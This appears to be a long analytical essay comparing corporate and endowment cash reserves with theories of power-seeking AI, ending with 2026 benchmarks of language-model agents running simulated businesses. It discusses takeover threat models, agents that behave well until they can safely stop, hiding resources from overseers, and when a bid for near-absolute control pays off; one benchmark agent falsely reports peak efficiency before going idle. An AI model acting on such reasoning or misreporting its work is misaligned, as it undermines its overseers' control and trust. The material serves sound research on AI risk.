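Other institutions with similar aims manage without endowments, so wanting to educate people does not by itself lead an organisation to build a large fund. When Hansmann wrote, Japan's private universities relied mostly on debt. In the United States, for-profit colleges have no endowments, and a third of two-year colleges reported none, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Endowment for a Rainy Day*. A for-profit college can ask its owners for money in a bad year, and a small public college may never have attracted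 large gifts.

Legal rules can also shrink or enlarge the fund. US law requires private foundations to spend at least 5% of their investments each year. In contrast, *Why Are University Endowments Large And Risky?* (2015) models universities that can legally pay out at most 7% a year, and with this limit the model reproduces actual university endowments. The limit does the most harm to universities with the best uses for the money, because it stops them from drawing heavily on the fund when they need to.

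Taxes on endowment income add a carrying cost. *Revisiting Henry Hansmann* (Tait, 2025) describes proposals to raise the tax rate for some universities from 1.4% to 21%. Congress settled on a top rate of 8% that summer. If a fund earns 7% a year, an 8% tax costs it about 0.6% of its value annually. A 21% tax would have cost about 1.5%, more than the carrying cost that limits a firm's reserve in the 2011 model by Bolton and colleagues.

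### Payouts after a bad year

Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, tested the same idea on about 200 US universities that award doctorates, rather than on Yale alone. Their payout data cover the market crashes of 2001–02 and 2008–09.

A typical university's rule is to spend 5% of its endowment's average value over the past three years each year. If the endowment is worth $80 million, $90 million and $100 million at the start of three successive years, the university takes out $4.5 million in the third. A crash later that year should not change the payment, because the rule uses only past values. If the endowment is insurance, the university should take out more than usual when money is short.

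Universities tended to do the opposite. In the working-paper version, Brown and colleagues estimated that when an endowment lost 10% in a year, the university paid out 8% to 11% less that year than otherwise expected. After a 10% gain, it paid out only 1% to 3% more. They had enough detail on 69 universities to calculate the payout each university's own rule required. When one of these endowments lost an amount equal to 10% of the university's budget, the university paid out about half a percentage point less of the endowment than its rule required, a large cut when normal payouts are about 5%.

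The cuts affected staff. After a loss of that size, a university had 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track academics and 6.5% fewer support staff than comparable universities in the same year. There was a further 6.1% reduction in these academics the next year. The number of administrators did not change significantly.

A law then in force stopped universities from spending gifts that had fallen below their original value, but accounting for it barely changed the results. A better justification may be that a university that had just lost a quarter of its endowment could reasonably spend less until the endowment recovered, as a firm short of cash does in the cash model.

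This can't easily explain the most striking result, which is that the cuts came mainly from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office. Near that value, a loss equal to 10% of the budget lowered the payout rate by 0.46 percentage points, but further away it had no significant effect. The date of a president's appointment has nothing to do with how much money a university needs, but it matters a lot to a president who doesn't want to leave a smaller fund than the last one did. Brown and colleagues call this endowment hoarding. Only 12% of their observations were that close to the starting value, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The result is still some of the best evidence that managers can come to treat an instrumental resource as a goal.

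### Charities with more than they seem to need

Core and colleagues looked for a similar problem in other non-profits. They predicted each organisation's endowment from its size, borrowing, income volatility, field and state, and called anything above the prediction "excess". If a charity holds an excess because it is saving for a new building, the excess should disappear once it has paid for the building. This happened in some cases, but 62% of the organisations that entered the top quarter by excess endowment were still there five years later, compared with 39% of companies in a similar test by Opler and colleagues. Organisations with a lasting excess did not expand their programmes or buildings much faster than others.

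Organisations in the top quarter also spent 1.8 percentage points less of their budgets on charitable programmes, against an average of 81%, and paid their chief executives about 8% more. Core and colleagues concluded that excess endowments are associated with agency problems.

The difference in pay comes to $12,000 a year on a salary of $150,000, which is a weak motive for hoarding millions, although managers may also value the security. The model explains only 24% of the variation in endowments, so some of the "excess" probably meets needs that the model omits. An excess is also bound to last longer at a charity than at a company, because a charity has no practical way to give the money back.

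Some trustees have taken far more. The Bishop Estate, a charitable trust in Hawaii, had a $10 billion endowment in 1997, and Fisman and Hubbard recount that its trustees invested some of the money in companies they owned. Donors may give less if they expect this. A later paper, *Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations*, found that non-profits in US states with weak oversight put a smaller share of donations into their endowments, and that their managers' pay followed donations more closely. Poorly governed US companies also saved less.

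It is also debatable whose wishes a hoarding manager ignores. Muermann and Smetters (2019) argue that any claim of an agency problem at an endowment must be made relative to its donors. Some donors want their name on a fund that lasts forever, and for them a large endowment is what they paid for. Hansmann would point to the large private foundations. Most of them chose to preserve their capital, even though few of their founders forbade them to spend it and they expect no further gifts that a show of thrift might attract.

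### Firms that expect the state to rescue them

State-owned firms provide a contrasting test of the theory, because they may have goals besides profit, such as protecting jobs or keeping prices low, but the state can also bail them out. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, meaning that a firm can overspend because it expects the state to cover its losses.

Suppose a firm can hold $100 million in reserve at a carrying cost of $1 million a year. Each year there is a 4% chance of a crisis in which the reserve would prevent a loss of $50 million, so the reserve is worth $2 million a year. That is more than it costs, and the firm should hold it. If the state would step in during three out of four crises, the reserve would be worth only $500,000 a year, and the firm should spend the money or pay it out.

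Megginson, Ullah and Wei (2014) studied Chinese firms that the state had partly privatised by selling shares, using data from 2000 to 2012. Firms in which the state kept a larger stake held less cash. The researchers attributed this to the soft budget constraint, the expectation that the state will rescue a firm that runs short of money. Easier loans from state-owned banks could produce the same pattern without any rescue. Either way, the firm holds less cash because it can get money from the state, much as a firm with a credit line can get it from a bank.

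This is better evidence about the cost of outside money than about the effect of goals. The firms also had private shareholders, and a firm that must keep unprofitable factories open may have little cash for that reason alone.

### Similar goals or similar managers?

Arts organisations, like drug companies, hold larger reserves when their income is risky and outside money is scarce. We would expect this if a reserve's usefulness doesn't depend much on the final goal. But the same sorts of people run these organisations, and they learn from one another. Hansmann noted that university trustees mostly come from business. They may find it hard to judge a physics department, but they can see whether the endowment has grown. Younger universities also tend to copy famous ones. In the late 1960s the Ford Foundation encouraged universities to buy growth stocks and spend some of the gains, and many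 changed their policies at about the same time. If two organisations hold similar reserves because they took the same advice, we should count them as closer to one piece of evidence than two.

If organisations hold reserves because reserves help them pursue their goals, the amount should vary with risk, and they should spend reserves in emergencies. If they hold reserves out of habit or because it serves managers' own interests, we should see them copying rules and paying attention to numbers that have no bearing on the mission. The differences between fields mostly fit the first explanation, but how universities behaved after a crash fits the second much better.

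Older cases suggest that organisations can accumulate wealth without modern accounting. Buddhist monasteries in ninth-century China and Christian monasteries in sixteenth-century England both became very rich, and in both countries the state seized their wealth, partly because it seemed excessive for the services they provided. Historians remember these monasteries because they were rich, so we can learn little from them about how often religious houses accumulate wealth. But they do show that an organisation with a large reserve risks having it taken by someone stronger.

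All of the organisations in these comparisons have human managers. Most managers want to keep their jobs, and a reserve helps with that whatever the organisation's goal is. If museums, insurers and universities all save because their managers share this goal, then their saving is weaker evidence than it appears that many different official goals lead to saving.

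## What the firm evidence implies for theories of power-seeking AI

Most managers want to keep their jobs whatever their organisation's purpose, but an AI agent may have no such wish. The mathematical arguments about power-seeking AI don't depend on such a wish, because they concern an agent that chooses the best available plan for whatever goal it has. That choice depends on the agent's options, costs and rivals, and firms provide evidence about all three.

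### A map with five places to end up

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and illustrates it with a small map. An agent starts at a junction, where it can shut down permanently or enter a room on the left or right. Once it enters a room, it can never leave. Each room has two spots. The agent can stay indefinitely at either spot in the right-hand room, but at only one in the left-hand room. If it visits the other spot there, it has to go straight back.

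Suppose each place has a score, and the agent wants the highest average score in the long run. Take five invented scores: 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. There are 120 ways to assign them to the five places, and each assignment is a different goal. The table shows how many of these goals each choice serves best:

| Choice | Where the agent can end up | Goals for which this is best |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | One place | 28 |
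| Go left | One place it can stay, and one it can visit every other step | 36 |
| Go right | Two places it can stay | 56 |

The right-hand room is most often the best choice because it has two chances of containing the highest score. A high score is worth less at the second spot on the left, because the agent can spend only half its time there. If that spot scores 7 and its neighbour scores 1, the best average in the left-hand room is 4, so the agent does better by going to a spot elsewhere that scores 5.

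Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Roughly, if the possibilities after one choice include a relabelled copy of those after another, the first choice is best under at least as many arrangements of the scores. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one possibility, so avoiding it is best under most arrangements. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a very patient player would have a reason to stay alive under most ways of scoring the outcomes, even if the scoring were nothing like the game's own.

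A firm that saves for a bad year keeps its options open because it doesn't know what next year will bring. The agent on the map, by contrast, knows the scores and the layout perfectly, and goes right because its favourite place happens to be there. Only an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal is uncertain about which way it will go. The theorem is therefore not about precautionary saving, and evidence that firms save against risk doesn't confirm it.

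Counting how many possible goals favour an action can mislead us about an agent whose goal we know. Like shutdown, a dividend is hard to reverse and leaves the firm able to do less. But even if most possible goals favoured keeping the cash, the firm's goal is to enrich its owners, so a dividend is the best use of any cash above the payout boundary.

The agent's patience also matters. The result for simple maps holds at any discount rate, but it requires a close match between the possibilities on each side. The version for more complicated environments covers agents that care only about the long-run average. Owners who discount the future may prefer a policy that eventually ends the firm, as in Dutta and Radner's model, where a firm that maximises the value of its payouts is certain to go bankrupt.

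Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources, to the detriment of other agents. They also gave an example in which moving to a more powerful position is a detour for most goals.

### Do the counts predict anything?

Thorstad objects that we can change the result by changing how many states we include in the model. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, most ways of assigning scores to the states favour going there, so we could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. This sounds absurd because we expect the agent to treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But if it does, we can predict little about its choice from the number of states.

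Corporate cash raises the same difficulty, because whether a payout opens more possibilities than it closes depends on whose possibilities we count. Paying out $10 million is one outcome for the firm but thousands of outcomes for its owners, since each owner can spend the money differently.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about real agents by rearranging the values they assign to outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one, because people don't acquire their values at random. AI systems don't acquire theirs at random in training either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good goals, but think it may be hard to find goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

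The count is therefore a reason to check an agent's goals, but we can't use it to estimate how often those goals will be dangerous, because that depends on how training shapes them. We can learn little about this from firms, because people choose a firm's official goal directly rather than instilling it through training.

### Taking resources and using them up

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) deals with resources directly. It models an agent in a universe divided into regions. The agent cares about the final state of some regions and can take resources from one region to use in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and yields more, as solar panels do once they have generated more energy than it took to make them.

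Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, and extracting resources there would, on balance, let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan then extracts resources from that region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region a little, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the loss there.

They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it cares about a workshop with three 0s but not about a village with five bits, it burns three village bits to turn the workshop's 0s into 1s. It has no reason to burn the other two, but it would burn all five if the workshop had three hundred 0s.

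In both cases the agent finishes with no stored energy. Only the final arrangement of the bits counts, so leftover energy is worthless. The agent consumes resources without building a reserve, as a firm does when every dollar it can raise earns more in its project than in the bank. If we judged an AI agent by the balance left in its account, we could mistake heavy consumption for restraint.

**Goals that are never satisfied.** People often worry about AI agents whose goals have no natural end, such as making as many paperclips as possible. A firm's official goal has no natural end either, since its owners can always use another dollar. In the 2011 model by Bolton and colleagues, a carrying cost of 1% a year is still enough to give the firm a finite cash target, so having an endless goal doesn't imply building an endless reserve. The endless goal matters more for growth, because the model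 limits the firm's cash relative to its capital but doesn't limit the capital itself.

A goal that can be completed usually gives an agent less reason to accumulate resources. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that a player who mainly cares about one timed chess game has no reason to use its clock time to gather resources. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) Omohundro's chess robot has more use for money because its goal is to win as many games as possible.

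But a limited goal is not always safe. Bostrom's agent keeps checking that it has really made its 32 paperclips, and an insurer that only wants to avoid ruin should let its surplus grow forever. Both can get closer to being certain of success but never reach certainty, so they have no reason to stop accumulating resources if storing them has no drawback.

Holding cash has a carrying cost, so a firm's owners prefer a payout once the firm has saved enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave out this kind of cost when they reason that resources are "never detrimental" because they only add to what an agent can do.

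Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems account for the resources an agent uses to obtain more, since it must get back at least as much as it uses. They argue that the Earth easily meets this condition. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and plants and other living matter on an average square metre contain about 100 million joules more. But taking that energy also requires overcoming anyone who objects. They accept that an agent not much stronger than humanity may do better by trading. It would trade only while trading brought in more than taking did.

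Firms mostly buy what they need, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would do if they could take it without punishment.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that designers could tell the agent to give the human region a high weight. The agent would then move resources into the region instead of out of it. That helps the inhabitants only if the agent values what they value. An agent that gives the village's bits a high weight but prefers 1s will still change them all to 1s, even if the villagers had arranged them in a pattern they liked.

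### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him achieve many goals, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has even less reason to gather resources, since doing so would delay the milk. On this view, *The Superintelligent Will* infers too quickly that an agent is likely to pursue what would help it.

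The firm data support this distinction. A dollar slightly above the payout boundary still makes bankruptcy a little less likely, but it isn't worth keeping. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the related problem that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that raises the chance of success promotes the goal, then knowing that cash promotes a firm's goal isn't enough to predict what the firm will do with it.

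Gallow also tested the thesis mathematically, by imagining an agent with desires drawn at random. In a single decision between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it has no special tendency to acquire resources. When there are more options or a series of decisions, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve its current desires, and actions that give it more choices later.

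Having more choices later is different from having more resources. A firm that spends its cash on a specialised factory may own as much as before but have fewer ways to use it. Gallow's result therefore fits the preference for flexible resources better than accumulation in general. Flexibility also has drawbacks. Gallow notes that having more options than others can provoke resentment and competition. Three of the eleven firms that won lawsuits soon merged with other companies, possibly because their cash attracted buyers. Rulers also seized the wealth of rich monasteries.

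Some people answer that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that the cost would hardly matter. Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't know that its costs are low without knowing its desires. This is only partly convincing, because some costs depend little on an agent's goals. The fee for issuing shares, for example, depends on banks and investors, whatever the firm plans to do with the money. An agent that was better at negotiating or designing power stations would face lower costs for almost any goal.

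Grace observes that controlling the universe might help her find romance, but that it would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. An AI agent would reach the opposite conclusion about its own goals only if taking control were easy enough to beat every more modest plan, not merely easier than it is for her.

### When more power is clearly better

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He describes a position by the set of gambles it makes available. If one position offers every gamble another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position improves on the other in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small risk to reach it. More money, energy or computing power can improve a position in this way because they help with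 almost any task, although Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation.

Real choices usually involve giving something up. Tarsney proved that some positions then can't be ranked by power at all unless we know more about the agent's goals. Take a case with four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it make any outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table shows how well two agents would do on average, if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0:

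| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are good | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that mainly fears disaster will tend to prefer a cash reserve, which offers protection, while one that mainly hopes for a rare success will tend to prefer a bet such as developing a risky drug. This is another reason we can't use cash alone to judge how much an organisation wants power.

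Tarsney identifies absolute power as an important exception. An agent that had it could bring about any outcome, so no position could be better for any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. How much an agent would risk for it depends on its chance of achieving its goal by ordinary means. If that chance is 90%, and a failed bid for control would ruin it, the agent should make the bid only if it is more than 90% likely to succeed. If the ordinary chance is 20%, a bid with a 25% chance of success is worth making.

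Firms have never had a real chance of near-absolute power. They operate in what Tarsney calls a multipolar world, where even the most powerful cannot hope for total control and pursuing power is risky. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in that setting, which fits the wide variation in how much cash firms hold. But we can't infer from this variation that an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power would also be restrained.

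Thorstad thinks even this leaves a large gap between useful power and catastrophe. In the theorems, having power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent's goal might be to save the whales. To show that many agents would disempower humanity, we would also need to show that they care very little about the harm. Thorstad doubts that training errors will make agents care so little. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine it was a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds. But such an answer is weak evidence about what a system would do if it had the power to act.

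### Which conditions carry over

Firms hold reserves under some conditions and give money up under others. The table shows what we know from firms about each condition, and what would make it hold or fail for an AI agent. The last two columns are inferences from the theory, not measurements.

| Condition | What firms show | Holds for an AI agent if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside resources are costly** | Firms that expect trouble raising money save more of their income | It has to ask for money or computing power and may be refused | Its operator supplies whatever the task needs, on demand |
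| **The future is uncertain** | Organisations with riskier income usually hold more, although the most precarious may do best to save nothing | Its tasks are long and their costs unpredictable | Its tasks are short, or it knows what they will need |
| **Holding resources is costly** | In the 2011 model, a cost of 1% a year caps the reserve at about a fifth of capital | Idle hardware loses value, or unspent money could serve the goal now | Storage is free and the agent has no better use for the resource |
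| **Returns diminish** | Once a firm has funded its good projects, another dollar is worth no more inside it than outside | The goal can be completed, or extra resources soon stop helping | Every further unit helps as much as the last |
| **Substitutes are available** | A dependable credit line cuts the best cash target by more than half | It can rent computing power by the hour and trust the supplier | The supplier may cut it off when it most needs help |
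| **Someone oversees it** | Weakly supervised managers sometimes hoard cash and sometimes spend it on expansion | People can see what it controls and can cheaply take it back | It can hide resources, or replacing it would be very disruptive |
| **It has rivals** | Firms hold more cash when their opportunities overlap with those of competitors, but may also invest early to get ahead | Other agents want the same scarce resources | No other agent is strong enough to compete |

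These conditions can conflict. Renting computing power reduces the reserve an agent needs but makes the agent depend on its supplier. If many agents rent from the same supplier and all need more at once, they face the problem companies had in early 2020, when many drew on their credit lines before they needed the money.

Rivals can also give an agent a reason to hold resources it never expects to spend, as with the ferry company that needed cash only to deter a price war. Reserves could therefore be larger in a world with many AI agents than in a world with one agent and secure supplies. An agent with no serious rivals might hold very little in reserve and still control almost everything.

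The most important difference may be how an agent completes its goal. A firm achieves its goal by paying money to its owners, so it has a reason to give up cash. An agent told to complete a project within a budget and return what is left would have a similar reason. An agent told to maximise an account balance would not, because the money would be its goal. Its saving would therefore not be evidence for or against instrumental convergence.

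Another difference is that an operator may be able to copy an AI agent, inspect its records or replace it overnight, which no shareholder can do with a chief executive. In the earlier example of managers who waste surplus cash, halving the cost of replacing them halved the surplus that owners would tolerate. Being easy to replace should limit an AI agent's hoarding in the same way. But a company that has let one system run its supply chain for years may find that system as hard to replace as an entire management team.

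### Does the argument prove too much about corporations?

Grace sets out the basic case for AI catastrophe in three steps. Superhuman AI systems will probably have goals. Those goals will probably be very bad for people, partly because most goals give a system reason to seek control over everything. Such systems would be able to take control of the future from humans.

She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, and "maximise revenue" is not what people ultimately want. A large corporation can do far more than any individual. Yet few people expect corporations to wipe out humanity. If the argument works equally well for corporations, Grace says, it must be missing something. She accepts that corporations seek power and cause problems, but says people and other organisations have so far kept those problems roughly under control.

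The obvious reply is that corporations differ from AI systems. Grace anticipates several differences, and Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied along these lines in 2022. Each difference preserves the case for worrying about AI but makes it depend on a further claim.

Corporations are made of people. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and most of them don't want to destroy the world. If this makes corporations safer than AI agents, then a powerful organisation with a bad official goal can still be fairly safe, as long as enough of its work passes through people who might object. Corporations would also become less reassuring as they hand more of that work to AI agents.

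A second difference is ability. A corporation can combine the work of thousands of people, but it can't think of something that no human being could think of. If this is why corporations are safe, then having goals and wanting resources is not enough to make a system dangerous, and the danger also depends on how capable it is. Grace argues that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

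Corporations are also inconsistent. Those with cash targets follow them only loosely, and managers often want different things from owners. Perhaps a corporation that pursued profit with perfect consistency would be much more dangerous. But a system can be useful without being consistent, and AI systems might be like that. Grace calls such systems "pseudo-agents". One might run a shop profitably in ordinary circumstances without searching for strange new ways to make money. She thinks customers may prefer this, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. Competition could favour more consistent systems if they earned more. Alchian's argument suggests that this pressure is limited, since a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals.

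Finally, the law restrains corporations. A court can fine a company, seize its assets or send its managers to prison. Anyone who gives this reply accepts that outside restraint can work on a powerful agent that doesn't share society's goals. It could also work on AI agents, if the authorities can detect what they do and hold someone responsible. An AI agent can't go to prison, but its operator can, and a bank can freeze the account it uses. The restraint would fail if the agent could hide its resources or had become stronger than the institutions enforcing the law.

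Grace's argument therefore refutes the claim that bad goals and a desire for resources are enough to produce catastrophe, but it doesn't show that AI agents will be as manageable as corporations. The four differences are all matters of degree, and AI agents could exceed corporations on all four.

### Would AI agents collect rents?

The economist Robin Hanson used the research on managers and owners to challenge a different account of how AI might go wrong, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Christiano described a gradual loss of control. In one part, AI systems get better at whatever people can easily measure, and society drifts away from what people actually want. In another, some systems learn to seek influence and behave well only until they can safely stop.

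Hanson interpreted this as a prediction about agency rents. An agency rent is the amount someone earns above what they could get elsewhere because their employer can't monitor them perfectly. He replied that economists have studied this problem for decades, and their models don't generally predict worse results when the worker is cleverer than the employer.

The rent depends on how much a manager could steal and how likely the firm is to catch the theft. Suppose a manager could steal $1 million, with a 50% chance of being caught and losing both the money and the job. The expected gain from stealing is $500,000, so to deter the theft, the job must be worth at least $1 million more to the manager than the next best one. If the chance of being caught were 90%, the required rent would fall to about $111,000. The manager's intelligence doesn't appear in this calculation, but it would matter a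 great deal if a cleverer manager were harder to catch. This is close to Christiano's worry about systems that behave well until it is safe to stop.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson concluded that the existing models neither rule out Christiano's scenarios nor lend them much support. The models rarely consider a principal (the employer or owner) who is much less capable than the person or system doing the work, and small changes in their assumptions can change their results a lot. Carlier and Davidson thought that estimating the rents AI systems might collect could still be useful, but that rents are too narrow a measure of the danger, since an AI system could do great harm without earning anything.

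They also noted that the models usually assume enforceable contracts and workers who work for pay. Neither assumption fits an AI agent well, since it may have no wage to lose. Its nearest equivalent to a rent would be control over budgets, data or computing power beyond what its task requires. This resembles the "corporate wealth" that Donaldson thought managers were maximising, and an operator could measure it by comparing what the agent controls with what the task needs.

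## What AI agents do when they manage resources

Researchers can most easily compare what an agent controls with what its task needs in a simulation, where they can see every transaction. During 2026 several groups put language-model agents in charge of simulated companies, gave them money and a financial goal, and recorded what they did. The agents could look up accounts, set prices or ask investors for funds. Another group gave agents ordinary office tasks and recorded whether they took money or computing access that nobody had given them.

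These tests measure different things. An agent may run out of money because it plans badly, even if more money would help it. A skilled planner may build a large reserve only because someone told it to.

### Eleven years as a finance chief

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a simulation called EnterpriseArena. The agent acts as chief financial officer of a consumer lender that starts with $15 million in cash. A run lasts up to 132 months, but it ends immediately with a score of zero if cash falls below zero.

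Each month the agent can either close the books to get an accurate picture of the company's finances, request debt or equity, or do nothing. A request may fail. If it succeeds, the company gets 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later. In the 2011 model by Bolton and colleagues, a firm should raise money only when its cash has run out, but here that would be too late.

Han and colleagues tested eleven models and two experienced finance professionals. The table shows the professionals and six of the models, with averages in millions of dollars:

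| | Runs that survived | Money raised | Peak cash | Months with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 100% | 207 | 181 | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 92 | 100 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 62 | 54 | 83% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 73 | 78 | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 31 | 56 | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 26 | 52 | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2 | 39 | 99% |

Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions turned from good to bad. The professionals had prepared by raising money in the first 20 months. They made an average of four or five requests each, three-quarters of which succeeded, and spent almost all the other months closing the books. The published averages imply that one of them borrowed about $150 million and the other borrowed nothing, so it was possible to survive with or without borrowing.

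*Procedural Graphs* (2026), which reused the simulation in September, describes three successive crises that agents had to survive, the last of which was a general shortage of liquidity in month 112.

Nine of the eleven models never averaged a peak reserve above $56 million, mainly because they did so little. GPT-5.4 looked around in the first month and then did almost nothing until the money ran out. Qwen3.5-397B forecast repeatedly but never closed the books, and it put off asking for money until the cash was nearly gone. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model from the same family, kept asking for funds and survived four times out of five. A low reserve in this test is therefore a sign of poor planning rather than a lack of interest in resources.

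The peak-cash figures partly reflect survival, because a run that survives has more time to build up cash. GLM-5's average is high largely because of its one surviving run, which scored about $146 million, close to the professionals' average of $152 million.

The score also rewards cash directly. It equals the final cash balance plus five times the last year's revenue, minus $5,000 for each time the agent looked something up. Cash made up $137 million of the professionals' $152 million score. The formula doesn't subtract debts or the claims of new shareholders, so an agent could add $10 million to its score by borrowing that much shortly before the end and leaving it in the bank. The company also pays no dividends, so it has no payout boundary. We therefore can't infer from the professionals' final balance how much cash a lender should hold. Their survival is better evidence of planning,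 because a company that runs out of cash fails however the researchers score it.

Han and colleagues give a headline figure of 16% for the share of the models' runs that survived, but the eleven models' survival rates in their results average about 19%. (The 26% average they print includes the professionals.) Gemini 3.1 Pro probably explains the difference. Its 50% survival rate can't come from five runs, and its other figures fit two runs, one of which survived. In that case nine runs survived in total, which is 16% of the 55 runs there would have been with five per model.

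### Staying solvent and making money

An agent whose goal is to accumulate cash may have to spend most of it first. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, June 2026) gave 16 models a software start-up with $1 million and no customers. The goal was to have as much cash as possible after 500 days. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more cash than they started with. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, ended with $12.6 million, less than the $15.8 million that a simple rule-based program made.

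Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash. Its best run ended with about $71,000. Three other models never went bankrupt, but their best runs ended with $365,000, $75,000 and $44,000. These agents tried to conserve their cash but lost most of it, because their companies had few customers and still had bills to pay.

The fixed end date also affects how the agents treat cash. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a cash cushion, became more passive and had no customers left by the middle of its best run. GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer count fall to zero by day 420 and still finished with $11.3 million. Running a business down can make sense when only the cash on day 500 counts. Most firms have no fixed end date, so their owners would usually want them to keep investing.

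*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026) put eight companies, most of them run by language models, into the same market with $500,000 each. Avoiding bankruptcy was much easier than making a profit. Of 216 results, 16 were bankruptcies, but in 145 the company ended up worth less than when it started.

GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average gain of $117,000 and no bankruptcies in 24 runs. It repeatedly cut its stock and unused capacity, which cost money to hold. This fitted its financial goal, whereas an agent trying to accumulate as many resources as possible would have kept both. GPT-5.6 Sol came second by spending more on marketing and capacity, then shrinking the company when demand weakened.

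Yan and colleagues also tested what each model did to its rivals, by rerunning the market with a rule-based program in its place:

| | Own result, compared with the program | Rivals' combined result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,000 | +$350,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$132,000 | −$221,000 |

The two models gained similar amounts for themselves, but rivals did better alongside Astra and worse alongside Sol. An agent's earnings are therefore a poor guide to how much it takes from others. However, these results are averages over only three versions of the market, and in one of them the companies' combined result was better with Sol than with the program.

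### Cash that should have become coffee

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests an agent that starts with 40,000 yuan and runs 20 vending machines for 180 days. The agent has no reason to hold a reserve because its cash can go below zero without interest or risk of closure, which is close to the Modigliani–Miller benchmark. Its score is its cash plus its unexpired stock, valued at the purchase price. Buying stock therefore leaves the score unchanged at first, and the score rises only when the agent sells stock at a profit.

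| | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Shelf space filled | Stock wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% | 0.6% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 65% | 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% | 0.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but on an average day a quarter of its machines were completely empty. Its stock earned a daily gross profit of about 6% of what it cost, the highest of any model, which suggests that holding more stock would have been profitable. Some machines were empty while products they needed were in the warehouse, so delivery was part of the problem.

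Other agents bought too much. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, including some that had not sold in that time. It ordered 80 more units of one of these when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. The agent paid rent on the unsold stock and got nothing for it, although the stock would look like accumulation on a balance sheet. Repeating an old order without checking it is a simpler explanation than a drive to acquire things. Shi and colleagues present such cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are.

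An agent can also hold cash because it has stopped working. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) simulates a market with two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The tested model runs one of the roasters for 90 days and tries to make as much profit as possible. In the first version, from June 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 did nothing on an average of 40 of the 90 days. On day 26 of one run, it still had $13,225 of its original $15,000 and 78 kilograms of coffee in stock. It wrote that the business was running at peak efficiency, then stopped trading for the rest of the run.

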